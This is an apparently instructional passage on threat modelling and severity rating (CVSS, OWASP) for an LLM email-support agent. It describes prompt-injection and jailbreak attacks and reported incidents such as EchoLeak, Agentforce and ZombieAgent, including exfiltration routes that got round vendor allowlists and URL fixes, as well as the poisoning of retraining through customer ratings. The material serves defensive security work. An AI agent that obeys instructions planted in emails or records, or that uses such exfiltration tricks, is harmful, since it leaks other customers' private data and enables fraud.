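Anyone who can enter free text into a model can try to bypass its restrictions. Attackers claim a role that would entitle them to an answer, disguise the request with odd spelling or encoding, build up to it over several messages, or have another LLM reword it until the model complies. Limiting users to a menu of fixed questions would remove this threat, but few LLM products would still be useful.

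A jailbroken chatbot mostly returns text to the person who asked for it, which may embarrass the company or help someone commit a crime. If the model can also issue refunds, that person can get money.

Developers now report low success rates for direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by the company's own attack model. Instructions hidden in material that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the team should worry more about hidden instructions than direct attacks.

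Text in the user's prompt doesn't always come from the user. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a link with a prompt in its web address. One click opened Copilot and submitted the attacker's text. Copilot's protection against data leaks covered only the initial request, so the attackers got round it by having Copilot do everything twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. If the support company adds a chat window, it can avoid this threat by never submitting text from a link automatically.

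### Through content the model reads

A database can keep commands and data apart because a programmer can send the command first, with placeholders for the data, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling them in. An LLM has no such stage because it computes each new token from all the text before it, including the tokens that mark the system prompt. Training makes a model more likely to obey the system prompt than instructions in an email, but the right wording can overcome this tendency. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

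The support assistant can't simply ignore requests in emails, because customers write to make them. "Please refund my order" is both data and an instruction, so the model has to judge which requests the company would want it to carry out.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or tool result. The attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then write a final reply that gave no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance.

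Many of those attempts were drafts, so a practised attacker probably did better than 3.2%. But participants, unlike a stranger, could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which function call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

That bound may not hold for the support assistant. A fraudster can write again after each reply, which the competition did not allow, and does not need to hide anything in the reply because no honest user will read it.

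Success also depends on the number of attempts. The figures below, for Anthropic's Claude models, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and The Decoder's article on Opus 5:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
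| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, added safeguards | Not reported | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 2.0% after 15 |

If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, presumably because almost no attack works on some test cases, so the team can't calculate the risk of a long campaign from a single-attempt rate. The results for Opus 4.6 also depend heavily on the setting.

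The support company can learn how well its assistant resists attacks only by testing the finished assistant. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which is an advance, but Anthropic ran that test on its own software, and the support company uses a different model that it fine-tuned itself.

Safeguards outside the model also help. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%, while an earlier set cut it only to 7.6%.

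Web pages and tool descriptions carry the same threat as emails. An agent reads a description to learn what a tool does, so whoever runs an outside tool server can plant instructions there. The instructions may even come from a reputable supplier. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and has said it will stop. This threat exists only when an agent has internet access or outside tools. Without them, the support assistant would still face the threat from emails.

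### Planted text that stays in the system

A hostile email normally affects one conversation, but text that the system stores can affect many. Once the document store is live, anyone who can edit a document can change what the assistant tells every customer who asks about its topic. The company could accidentally give customers the same power by adding well-answered emails to the store as examples, because one customer's words would then appear in other customers' prompts. Having a second person approve each change would limit both threats, and keeping old versions would make harmful changes easier to undo.

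Persistent memory creates a similar threat. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists four uses of a flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI fixed on 16 December 2025. In one, a hidden instruction got ChatGPT to save another instruction in its memory, where it could influence later conversations. The support assistant has no persistent memory, so its team can rule out this threat for now.

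The company can't rule out feedback poisoning, because it retrains the model each month on replies that customers mark as helpful. Customers' ratings help determine which replies become training examples, although rating a reply doesn't let a customer write it. If a fraudster obtains a false refund by prompt injection and then marks the reply as helpful, the next version of the model will train on an example in which that kind of email led to a refund, and may grant such refunds more readily. The company could stop training on ratings, or exclude every conversation that involved a refund from the training set.

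A similar problem arises in federated learning, where a dishonest participant can send false updates to the shared model and the company can't inspect the data behind them.

### Through what the model may do

An attacker who controls the model's output can use any permissions the surrounding program grants the model. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi) therefore draws the model as a process rather than a data store. A STRIDE analysis of a data store would not cover spoofing or elevation of privilege.

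If a program runs code that the model writes, running it in an isolated environment without passwords or network access limits the harm. If the model writes database queries, a customer's email can influence which rows they return or delete. The team can avoid this by writing the queries itself and letting the model supply only a value such as an order number. The program still has to check that the customer is entitled to see that order.

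A filter on prompts and replies may miss an attack that works through function calls. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays a claim by the security company Rein Security that its researchers found a five-stage attack on an unnamed retailer's assistant on 12 March 2026. The attack began with the assistant's product comparison feature, which fetched outside web pages, and could end with actions on the retailer's internal systems. The main chat screened out requests unrelated to shopping, but the ordinary search box did so less strictly. Nobody outside the company can easily check this account, but the weakness is plausible. The support team should list every route by which text reaches the model, and log function calls as well as replies.

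In a system with several agents, an attacker may reach functions that the agent reading the hostile text doesn't have. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test on ServiceNow, a business software platform. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, put an instruction in a support ticket to fetch data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it called on other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email.

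ServiceNow told Costello the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. Costello thinks only a human check would fix the problem. That seems too strong, because a company could also restrict which agents may call each other. Without such restrictions, the team should treat each agent as having all the permissions of every agent it can call. The support assistant is a single agent, so this threat doesn't apply yet.

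### How one email becomes a leak

So far, the assistant could leak only documents and whatever it memorised from old tickets. Suppose the company now adds an order lookup so that the assistant can tell customers where their parcels are. The lookup uses a database account that can read every customer's name, address and purchases. The scenario string doesn't change, because AR already includes D for databases, but the team has to add the order database to its data flow diagram and look for new threats.

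*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack on a comparable product, Agentforce, which runs agents on a company's customer records. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a stranger could put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and Salesforce would turn the submission into a customer record. When an agent later read the record during ordinary work, it followed the instructions, collecting company names and deal sizes and sending them out. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything.

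Zenity attributes the leak to a combination of three ingredients, all of which the support assistant now has:

| Ingredient | Agentforce | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A public enquiry form | Any email |
| Private data | Whatever records the agent's query tool could reach | Every customer's orders |
| A way to send data out | Links or images that the agent could display | The reply |

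A fraudster could email an ordinary-looking enquiry that includes instructions to find another customer's order. The orchestrating program passes the email to the model, whose output requests the lookup. The program runs the lookup with its own broad permissions and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes a reply containing the other customer's address, and the program sends it to the fraudster. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email and needed no click from the recipient.

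Removing any one of the three ingredients would prevent the leak, and vendors have often started by blocking the route by which data leaves. A researcher reported ForcedLeak, an earlier flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, in July 2025. Salesforce then restricted agents to a list of trusted web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Zenity's attack evaded that control by hiding the data in DNS requests, which computers send to locate a website. Salesforce closed this gap on 18 August 2026. Between ForcedLeak and this fix, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded another leak through public forms in Agentforce, and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

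An attack also got around one of OpenAI's fixes. After one leak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how the ZombieAgent attack instead supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and had ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed this about three months after the report. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported another way to extract data, even in a mode meant to restrict such leaks. It has since been patched.

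The support company can't stop the assistant from sending messages, because the assistant exists to answer emails, and it can't refuse emails from strangers. It therefore has to limit the private data the assistant can reach. The lookup should return only the sender's own orders, and the program, not the model, should identify the sender. Because a fraudster could still forge a customer's address, the program should send order details only to the address on the customer's account, even if the email gives a different return address.

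Another approach, called information flow control, is to track where data comes from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses it to block indirect prompt injection by fixed rules. In a strict version, software outside the model would refuse any sensitive action that untrusted text had influenced. That might suit an assistant that mostly handles its owner's requests. But the support assistant acts almost entirely on untrusted text, so a strict rule would also block honest customers' lookups and refunds.

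### Data and model leakage

The model can leak private data without any planted instructions, for example by repeating an address it memorised from an old ticket. With repeated queries, an attacker may also be able to infer whether a particular person's ticket was in the training data. Moia and colleagues mark both threats as affecting chatbots only, but include memorised data in their analysis of the mathematics application. The support team should keep both threats on its list even though its product is an agent, because fine-tuning on private data creates them. Removing personal details from the tickets before training largely prevents them.

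Customers can also extract the system prompt and retrieved documents, so the company should keep passwords and fraud rules out of both. A model can reveal another customer's conversation only if the program puts it in the prompt, which a programming error could cause. Sharing one model among all customers creates this risk. Keeping a separate context for each conversation reduces it, and running separate copies of the model reduces it further but costs more.

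Timing can reveal information even when the text stays hidden. Many chatbots send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but may not hide the length of each piece, which an eavesdropper can use to guess at the content. The support assistant sends each reply as a complete email, which removes this threat.

Caches can cause a different leak. To save computing time, a provider may store its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. A faster response then suggests that someone else has recently sent the same text. The company can prevent this by not sharing caches between customers. Slow and irregular email delivery would also make these small timing differences hard to measure.

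When a company rents a model, the provider might see its data. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and fake login details that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. The security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and tried the logins. Dragos found evidence that providers had been compromised and that companies in inference marketplaces, which resell access to models, were reading customers' prompts without authorisation. The newsletter doesn't give the share of prompts that leaked. The support company runs its own model, so it avoids this threat unless it sends emails to an outside service at busy times.

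### Exhausted resources and run-up bills

An attacker can send inputs that take unusually long to process, plant an instruction that starts a lengthy task before every answer, or use a stolen access key to run up the owner's bill. Moia and colleagues cite only five publications on these three threats, compared with ten on one type of jailbreak. This difference probably reflects researchers' interests more than the danger to companies.

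Agents are particularly expensive to abuse because they may reread the whole conversation at every step. If the prompt starts with *n* tokens and each step adds *r* more, the model reads this many tokens over *k* steps:

total = *kn* + *r* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

Suppose an email and its template take up 2,000 tokens, each document search adds 3,000, and the model rereads all the earlier text at every step. A five-step run then uses 40,000 tokens, while a fifty-step run uses about 3.8 million, or 94 times as many. One email that keeps the assistant searching can cost more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Caching within a conversation lowers the bill but doesn't remove the problem.

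This can also happen by accident. If the agent replies to a customer's automatic out-of-office message and triggers another one, the two systems may write to each other all night. The threat comes from an agent loop without a limit. The company can cap the steps per email, the length of an email and the number of replies to one address, but an attacker with many addresses could still use up the total budget and leave honest customers waiting.

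### Models on users' devices

A model on a user's phone or computer is exposed to extraction and malware, and anyone who extracts the file can retrain it to remove its refusals. Moia and colleagues cite three publications on extracting models from devices and one on disabling refusals by flipping individual bits in memory, so these threats have much less published evidence than prompt injection.

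Instead of moving the model to a server, the developer can use protected hardware, which runs a program where other software on the device can't read it. This makes extraction harder but not impossible. Moia and colleagues also list time-consuming tasks as a threat to their on-device chatbot, where they slow down the user's own device, although they suggest in passing that such tasks threaten models on servers instead.

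The support assistant runs in the cloud, so the team can leave this group out. If the company later releases an app for the assistant, the app mustn't contain a key that gives access to other customers' data.

### The support assistant's operation threats

The team's list for operation, including the new order lookup, looks like this:

| Threat | Attacker or cause | Design choice that creates it | Change that removes or limits it |
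|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email carries instructions that make the assistant disclose another customer's records | Outsider or customer | One assistant reads emails, can look up all orders and sends replies | Limit the lookup to the sender's own orders |
| A forged sender address obtains a customer's order details | Outsider | The program identifies customers by email address alone | Reply only to the address on the account |
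| An email triggers a refund that nobody owes | Outsider or customer | The refund function pays whatever the model's output requests | Check the order; require approval above a set sum |
| A customer gets the assistant to write abuse and publishes it | Outsider or customer | Customers can write anything | Check replies before sending them |
| An edited help page changes the assistant's answers | Insider, or an outsider with a stolen password | Staff edit the live document store | Have a second person approve changes |
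| Ratings teach the next model to approve false refunds | Customers working together | Monthly retraining on customers' ratings | Exclude refund conversations from training |
| A reply repeats personal details from an old ticket | Outsider or customer, or an accident | Fine-tuning on private tickets | Remove personal details before training |
| A reply reveals the system prompt or a confidential page | Outsider or customer, or an accident | Confidential text in the prompt or document store | Keep that text out of both |
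| One customer's conversation appears in another's reply | Programming error | All customers share one system | Separate the context and caches |
| Emails use up the computing budget | Outsider, or automatic replies | No limit on the agent loop | Cap steps, length and replies |
| An intruder takes the password for the payment service | Outsider using a flaw in the server software | The program calls the payment service directly | Install security updates; restrict what the password permits |

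The team decides to rate the first row before the others and calls it the email-disclosure threat. According to its entry in the threat model, the attacker needs only an email account and a suspicion that an LLM writes the replies. The attack requires no action from employees or other customers, and a successful email reveals someone's name, address and purchases without altering any records.

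## Rate severity with CVSS

The support team needs a severity rating to compare the email-disclosure threat with the others on its list. Most companies would use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, owns and maintains CVSS. An analyst rates a flaw on a few fixed metrics, and a formula converts those ratings into a score from 0 to 10.

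FIRST designed CVSS for flaws in existing software, but the support team has a threat it has described, not one it has found in a real system. Moia and colleagues had the same problem, so for each threat they assumed a system with the weakness that the attack requires. The support team can do the same. FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so a CVSS score measures how bad the flaw is but not how likely anyone is to look for it.

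The team starts with version 3.1, which Moia and colleagues chose in 2025 because it was still the most widely adopted.

### The eight base metrics

The base score depends on eight metrics. Each value has a fixed weight, except for scope, which determines the version of the formula that applies:

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
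| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62, or 0.68 if scope changes; high 0.27, or 0.5 if scope changes |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components that a different authority controls | Unchanged; changed |
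| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information the attacker learns | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can deny the service to others | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

The analyst first combines the three impact weights into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

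If the scope is unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

If the scope changes:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four weights give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is Impact + Exploitability, or 1.08 times that sum if the scope changes. The maximum is 10, and the analyst rounds any fraction up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

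Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. When scope is unchanged, exploitability contributes at most 3.9 points and impact at most 5.9, so an attack that anyone can carry out can't score high if it does little harm.

### Rating the email-disclosure threat

The team records a value and a reason for each metric:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
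| AV | Network | The email comes over the internet |
| AC | Low | In the team's tests, the same email works nearly every time |
| PR | None | Anyone can write to the support address |
| UI | None | The program processes every email without a person's help |
| S | Unchanged | The lookup reads a copy of the orders that no other program uses |
| C | High | The attacker can choose whose address to request |
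| I | Low | The attacker dictates part of a message that the company sends |
| A | None | The service keeps running |

The test result and the separate copy of the orders are assumptions about this example, and the score depends on both.

The integrity value is the most doubtful, because the attack alters no records. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness of information, and a reply that follows a fraudster's instructions is not trustworthy, so "low" is defensible. If integrity were rated "none", the final score would be 7.5.

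The calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568

Impact = 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217

Base score = 3.887 + 4.217 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2

The threat's severity is therefore high. The team should record the score vector `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N` next to the 8.2 so that colleagues can see the individual ratings behind the score and dispute any they disagree with.

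### Complexity and scope

Two of those letters can move the threat from medium to critical:

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scope | 8.2 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |
| Changed scope | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

FIRST rates attack complexity as low when the attacker "can expect repeatable success". The team can check this by sending the same email to the finished assistant many times. They could justify a high rating if the email rarely worked, or if the lookup required an order number that the attacker had to get from elsewhere. A filter added by the company would not justify a high rating, because FIRST excludes defences specific to one target from the base score.

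The scope depends on who else uses the data. FIRST counts a database that serves only one application as part of that application, so the team entered "unchanged". In many companies, the online shop and the warehouse would share an order database that has its own access rules. The leak would then affect a component outside the assistant's security scope, and "changed" would be the better value.

A trust boundary in the data flow diagram does not by itself show that an attack changes scope. The team drew one between the model and the orchestrating program, but the same company controls access to both. If the team counted every such crossing as a change of scope, nearly every prompt injection would get the higher score.

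Even when raters agree on the letters, the boundaries between bands are approximate. FIRST tuned the formula to match its experts' severity ratings and accepted deviations of about half a point, so a combination the experts considered high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. NIST (2022) notes that the equations represent the maintainers' expert opinion and that there has been no ground truth to check them against.

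### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is similar enough to the email-disclosure threat to test these judgements against. The assistant can search an organisation's emails and documents. The security company Aim Labs found the flaw and reported to Microsoft several ways of exploiting it, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*.

The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. According to a social-media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the email lay unread until someone asked Copilot a routine question and Copilot's search component retrieved it. Copilot then followed the instructions and leaked internal data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) attributes this to poor isolation between trust boundaries. The attack also used automatic tool calls and bypassed the browser rules that restrict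 which sites a page can contact.

The data at risk included chat histories and documents, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. On 11 June, the flaw appeared as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known flaws and their identifiers.

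Microsoft's rating appears in copies of the CVE record such as Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds its own ratings to CVE records, and Intruder reproduces its entry for EchoLeak. The two ratings differ in two letters:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| AV, AC, PR, UI | Network, low, none, none | The same |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
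| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference, and integrity for the other 0.7. The record's one-sentence description of the flaw doesn't explain either choice. Perhaps Microsoft treated Copilot and the documents as separate components, while NVD treated them as one service under a single authority. For integrity, the analysts may have disagreed about whether an attacker who controls the assistant's output has altered any data.

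The US cybersecurity agency CISA separately rates a flaw's technical impact, and its rating for EchoLeak varied too. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as "partial" on 11 June, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as "total" three days later.

The attack arguably needed user interaction, although Microsoft and NVD agreed that it didn't. FIRST's definition of user interaction includes a process that a user has started, and someone had to ask Copilot a question before it read the email. Changing the user interaction rating from "none" to "required" would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2. The support assistant doesn't have this ambiguity because its program starts work as soon as an email arrives.

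The published 9.3 also leaves out part of Microsoft's own vector. Besides the base metrics, version 3.1 has optional temporal metrics for facts that change over time, and Microsoft filled in all three: no working exploit code, an official fix, and a confirmed report. Their weights are 0.91, 0.95 and 1, and the analyst multiplies the base score by them:

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1

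EchoLeak rates as high rather than critical when its score includes every metric Microsoft recorded. A company comparing its own threats with published scores should check whether those scores include the temporal metrics.

If the order database were shared, the support assistant's base vector would be identical to Microsoft's. But Copilot could expose an organisation's internal documents, while the support assistant could expose only names, addresses and purchases. Both count as high confidentiality impact, so the 9.3 score doesn't reflect the difference.

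Attack complexity ratings can also vary between similar flaws. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw's attack complexity is rated high in its CVSS vector, but low in both ratings of EchoLeak. The GitLab attack may well have been harder, but readers can't tell from the scores whether the attacks differed or only the analysts' standards did.

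### The ratings of 52 threats

Moia and colleagues used the base metrics of version 3.1 to rate all 52 threats in their catalogue. They rated 15 as high, 29 as medium, eight as low and none as critical. These are some of the results:

| Threat | Vector, in the order AV/AC/PR/UI/S/C/I/A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a prompt leads the model to write a harmful database query | N/H/L/N/C/H/H/H | 8.5 |
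| Code execution through the model's output | N/H/N/R/C/H/H/H | 8.3 |
| Nine threats, mostly jailbreak prompts | N/L/L/N/U/L/H/L | 7.6 |
| Five threats with the same vector except for high complexity | N/H/L/N/U/L/H/L | 6.4 |
| Reverse engineering of a model on a device | P/H/L/N/U/H/N/N | 4.0 |

No threat was rated critical, largely because Moia and colleagues gave both of the top threats high complexity. With low complexity, SQL injection would score 9.9 and code execution 9.6. If the support team let its model write database queries, and tests showed that customers could reliably abuse them, the team would have good reason to rate SQL injection critical.

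The nine threats tie at 7.6 because their vectors are identical. Moia and colleagues reasoned that any successful jailbreak lets the attacker control the model's behaviour and see some sensitive data. They therefore rated all nine as high impact on integrity and low impact on confidentiality and availability. CVSS has no metric for how an attacker words a prompt, so techniques with the same access and consequences get the same score.

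The tie is correct on those assumptions, but it doesn't help a team decide what to fix first. The support team can avoid it by rating each jailbreak outcome separately. A jailbreak that makes the assistant write abuse does little harm, whereas one that triggers a customer lookup is part of the email-disclosure threat. The team should also check the assumed privileges. The 7.6 is for an attacker with an ordinary account, but attackers don't need an account to use the assistant, and correcting that alone would raise the score to 8.6.

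The score of 4.0 for reverse engineering reflects the low weight CVSS gives physical access, which is less than a quarter of the weight for network access. FIRST reasons that fewer people can touch a device than can reach it over the internet. But if the model is inside a phone app, every user holds the device, so the app's team may find 4.0 too low.

Other evidence suggests that CVSS distinguishes poorly between attacks on LLMs. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) rated 56 attacks with CVSS and three other methods and found little variation between types of attack. But they combined ratings from three LLMs, so some of the uniformity may come from the raters.

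### Where LLM threats fit badly

Attack complexity has only two values, low and high, but an attack on an LLM can have any success rate. Changing the value from low to high multiplies exploitability by 0.57, whatever the measured rate. For an email that works 3% of the time, "low" is more realistic if a fraudster can easily send a hundred of them, because at least one will probably succeed. The team should rate the whole campaign rather than a single attempt, and write the success rate and the permitted number of attempts beside the vector.

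Version 3.1 also has no metric for what the attacker knows. FIRST tells analysts to assume advanced knowledge of the target, including its usual configuration and default defences. Moia and colleagues defend leaving out the attacker's skill, arguing that ready-made exploits and LLMs now supply much of it and that the resources an attack requires matter more. That is reasonable for knowledge anyone can look up, such as the template of a public model, but not for the weights of a private one.

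If an attack needs those weights, the analyst can set attack complexity to high, since FIRST allows this when the attacker must collect information about the target beforehand. If only an employee could get them, the analyst can set privileges required to low or high instead. The team should choose one, because using both would lower the score twice for the same obstacle.

Harm to people outside the system is harder to include. FIRST defines the impact metrics by damage to a software component or its data, and places the number of customers, financial losses and threats to life outside CVSS. Suppose the email-disclosure attack reveals the new address of a customer hiding from a violent former partner. The confidentiality impact is high, but it would also be high if the attacker had collected thousands of addresses for junk mail.

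CVSS also has no metric for the size of a financial loss. The false refund scores 5.3 with low integrity impact and 7.5 with high, whether the loss is $20 or $20,000. The team has to record these facts in the threat's entry and consider them when it sets priorities.

CVSS is also poorly suited to flaws that no patch can remove, such as a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. Its temporal metric for remediation has a weight of 1 whether a fix is impossible or doesn't exist yet, and an official fix lowers that weight only to 0.95.

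Microsoft could fairly record an official fix for EchoLeak because it had closed that leak. The support team should not use the same value just because a supplier has trained its model to resist prompt injection better. The team would do better to record what the change prevents, such as lookups of other customers' orders, and treat the model's susceptibility as permanent.

### Version 4.0

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023). It addresses some of these problems:

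| Part of the rating | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for success | Attack complexity | Attack complexity, plus a new metric for attack requirements (AT) |
| User interaction | None or required | None, passive or active |
| Spread of harm | Scope | Separate impacts on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) |
| Facts that change over time | Three temporal metrics | One threat metric, exploit maturity (E) |
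| Safety | No metric | Environmental values that affect the score, and an optional note that doesn't |
| Calculation | Formula | Lookup table |

The attack requirements metric covers the "deployment and execution conditions or variables" of the vulnerable system, a phrase quoted in Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* (2023). These include race conditions, where an attacker may have to try many times before the timing is right. A prompt injection that works only sometimes is similar, so the team could record it here. But the metric has only two values, none and present, so it can't show how often the injection succeeds.

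With the original assumptions, the email-disclosure threat has this vector:

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

It scores 8.8, and other judgements change it as follows:

| Change to the vector | Score |
|---|---|
| High complexity, or attack requirements present | 8.3 |
| High confidentiality loss in a shared order database as well as in the assistant | 9.2 |
| High confidentiality loss in the shared database only | 7.7 |
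| No reported attacks or exploit code | 6.7 |

Complexity now lowers the score by only half a point, compared with 1.7 points in version 3.1, where it changed the rating from high to medium. Instead of disagreeing over scope, analysts now have to decide which system lost the data. That is easier to discuss but still affects the score, and an analyst who records the loss in only one place can get a lower score for a leak from a more widely used database.

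When no exploits are known, the threat metric lowers the support team's score by 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 in version 3.1. If the team leaves the metric blank, the calculation assumes the worst case, as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies. Leaving it blank seems wiser for prompt injection. An attacker can adapt published techniques to a new product in plain language, so the absence of reported attacks on this assistant is weak evidence that it is safe.

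Environmental metrics adjust the score to the organisation that runs the software. Both versions have them, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using them together with the threat metric. Security Blue Team's *Cracking the Code* notes that in version 4.0 they include safety values. An analyst can use these if tampering or an outage in a subsequent system could injure someone, such as when an LLM agent controls medical equipment. Confidentiality has no safety value, so the customer in hiding still doesn't affect the score.

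Version 4.0 also drops the remediation metric, so the score can no longer reflect whether a fix exists. There may also be few published version 4.0 ratings of LLM flaws to compare against. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, gives the version 3 score but lists version 4.0 as pending. The team can use either version but should use the same one for every threat, because the email-disclosure threat scores 8.2 in one and 8.8 in the other on the same facts.

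### Official guidance on AI flaws

Neither version of CVSS has a metric specific to AI, but FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) includes a framework that others could use to add their own metrics.

The CVE programme has concentrated on which AI flaws should get an identifier. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on this question from its AI working group, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly holds that if a model file runs malicious code when loaded, any CVE identifier belongs to the software that loaded the file, not to the weights. The programme's July 2026 forum on AI dealt mainly with using AI to discover flaws and reached no clear consensus on changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference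 Meeting Notes* (2026).

An identifier doesn't determine the score, and this guidance doesn't cover which complexity value to give an attack that works one time in thirty. Microsoft (2023) offers a more practical rule in its severity classification for AI flaws. The ability to inject text into a prompt counts as a vulnerability only if the text can substantially change the model's behaviour. By that rule, the support team has a vulnerability to rate if an email makes the assistant look up another customer's order, but not if the email merely reaches the model.

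## Rate severity with the OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology includes how likely anyone is to attempt an attack and how much money the company would lose, both of which a CVSS base score leaves out. The analyst scores a set of factors from 0 to 9, averages them into a likelihood and an impact, and looks up the severity for that combination in a matrix.

### Rating the email-disclosure threat

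OWASP divides likelihood into eight factors. The first four describe the attackers and the other four describe the weakness. Each has a short list of options with fixed scores:

| Factor | Options and scores | Email-disclosure threat |
|---|---|---|
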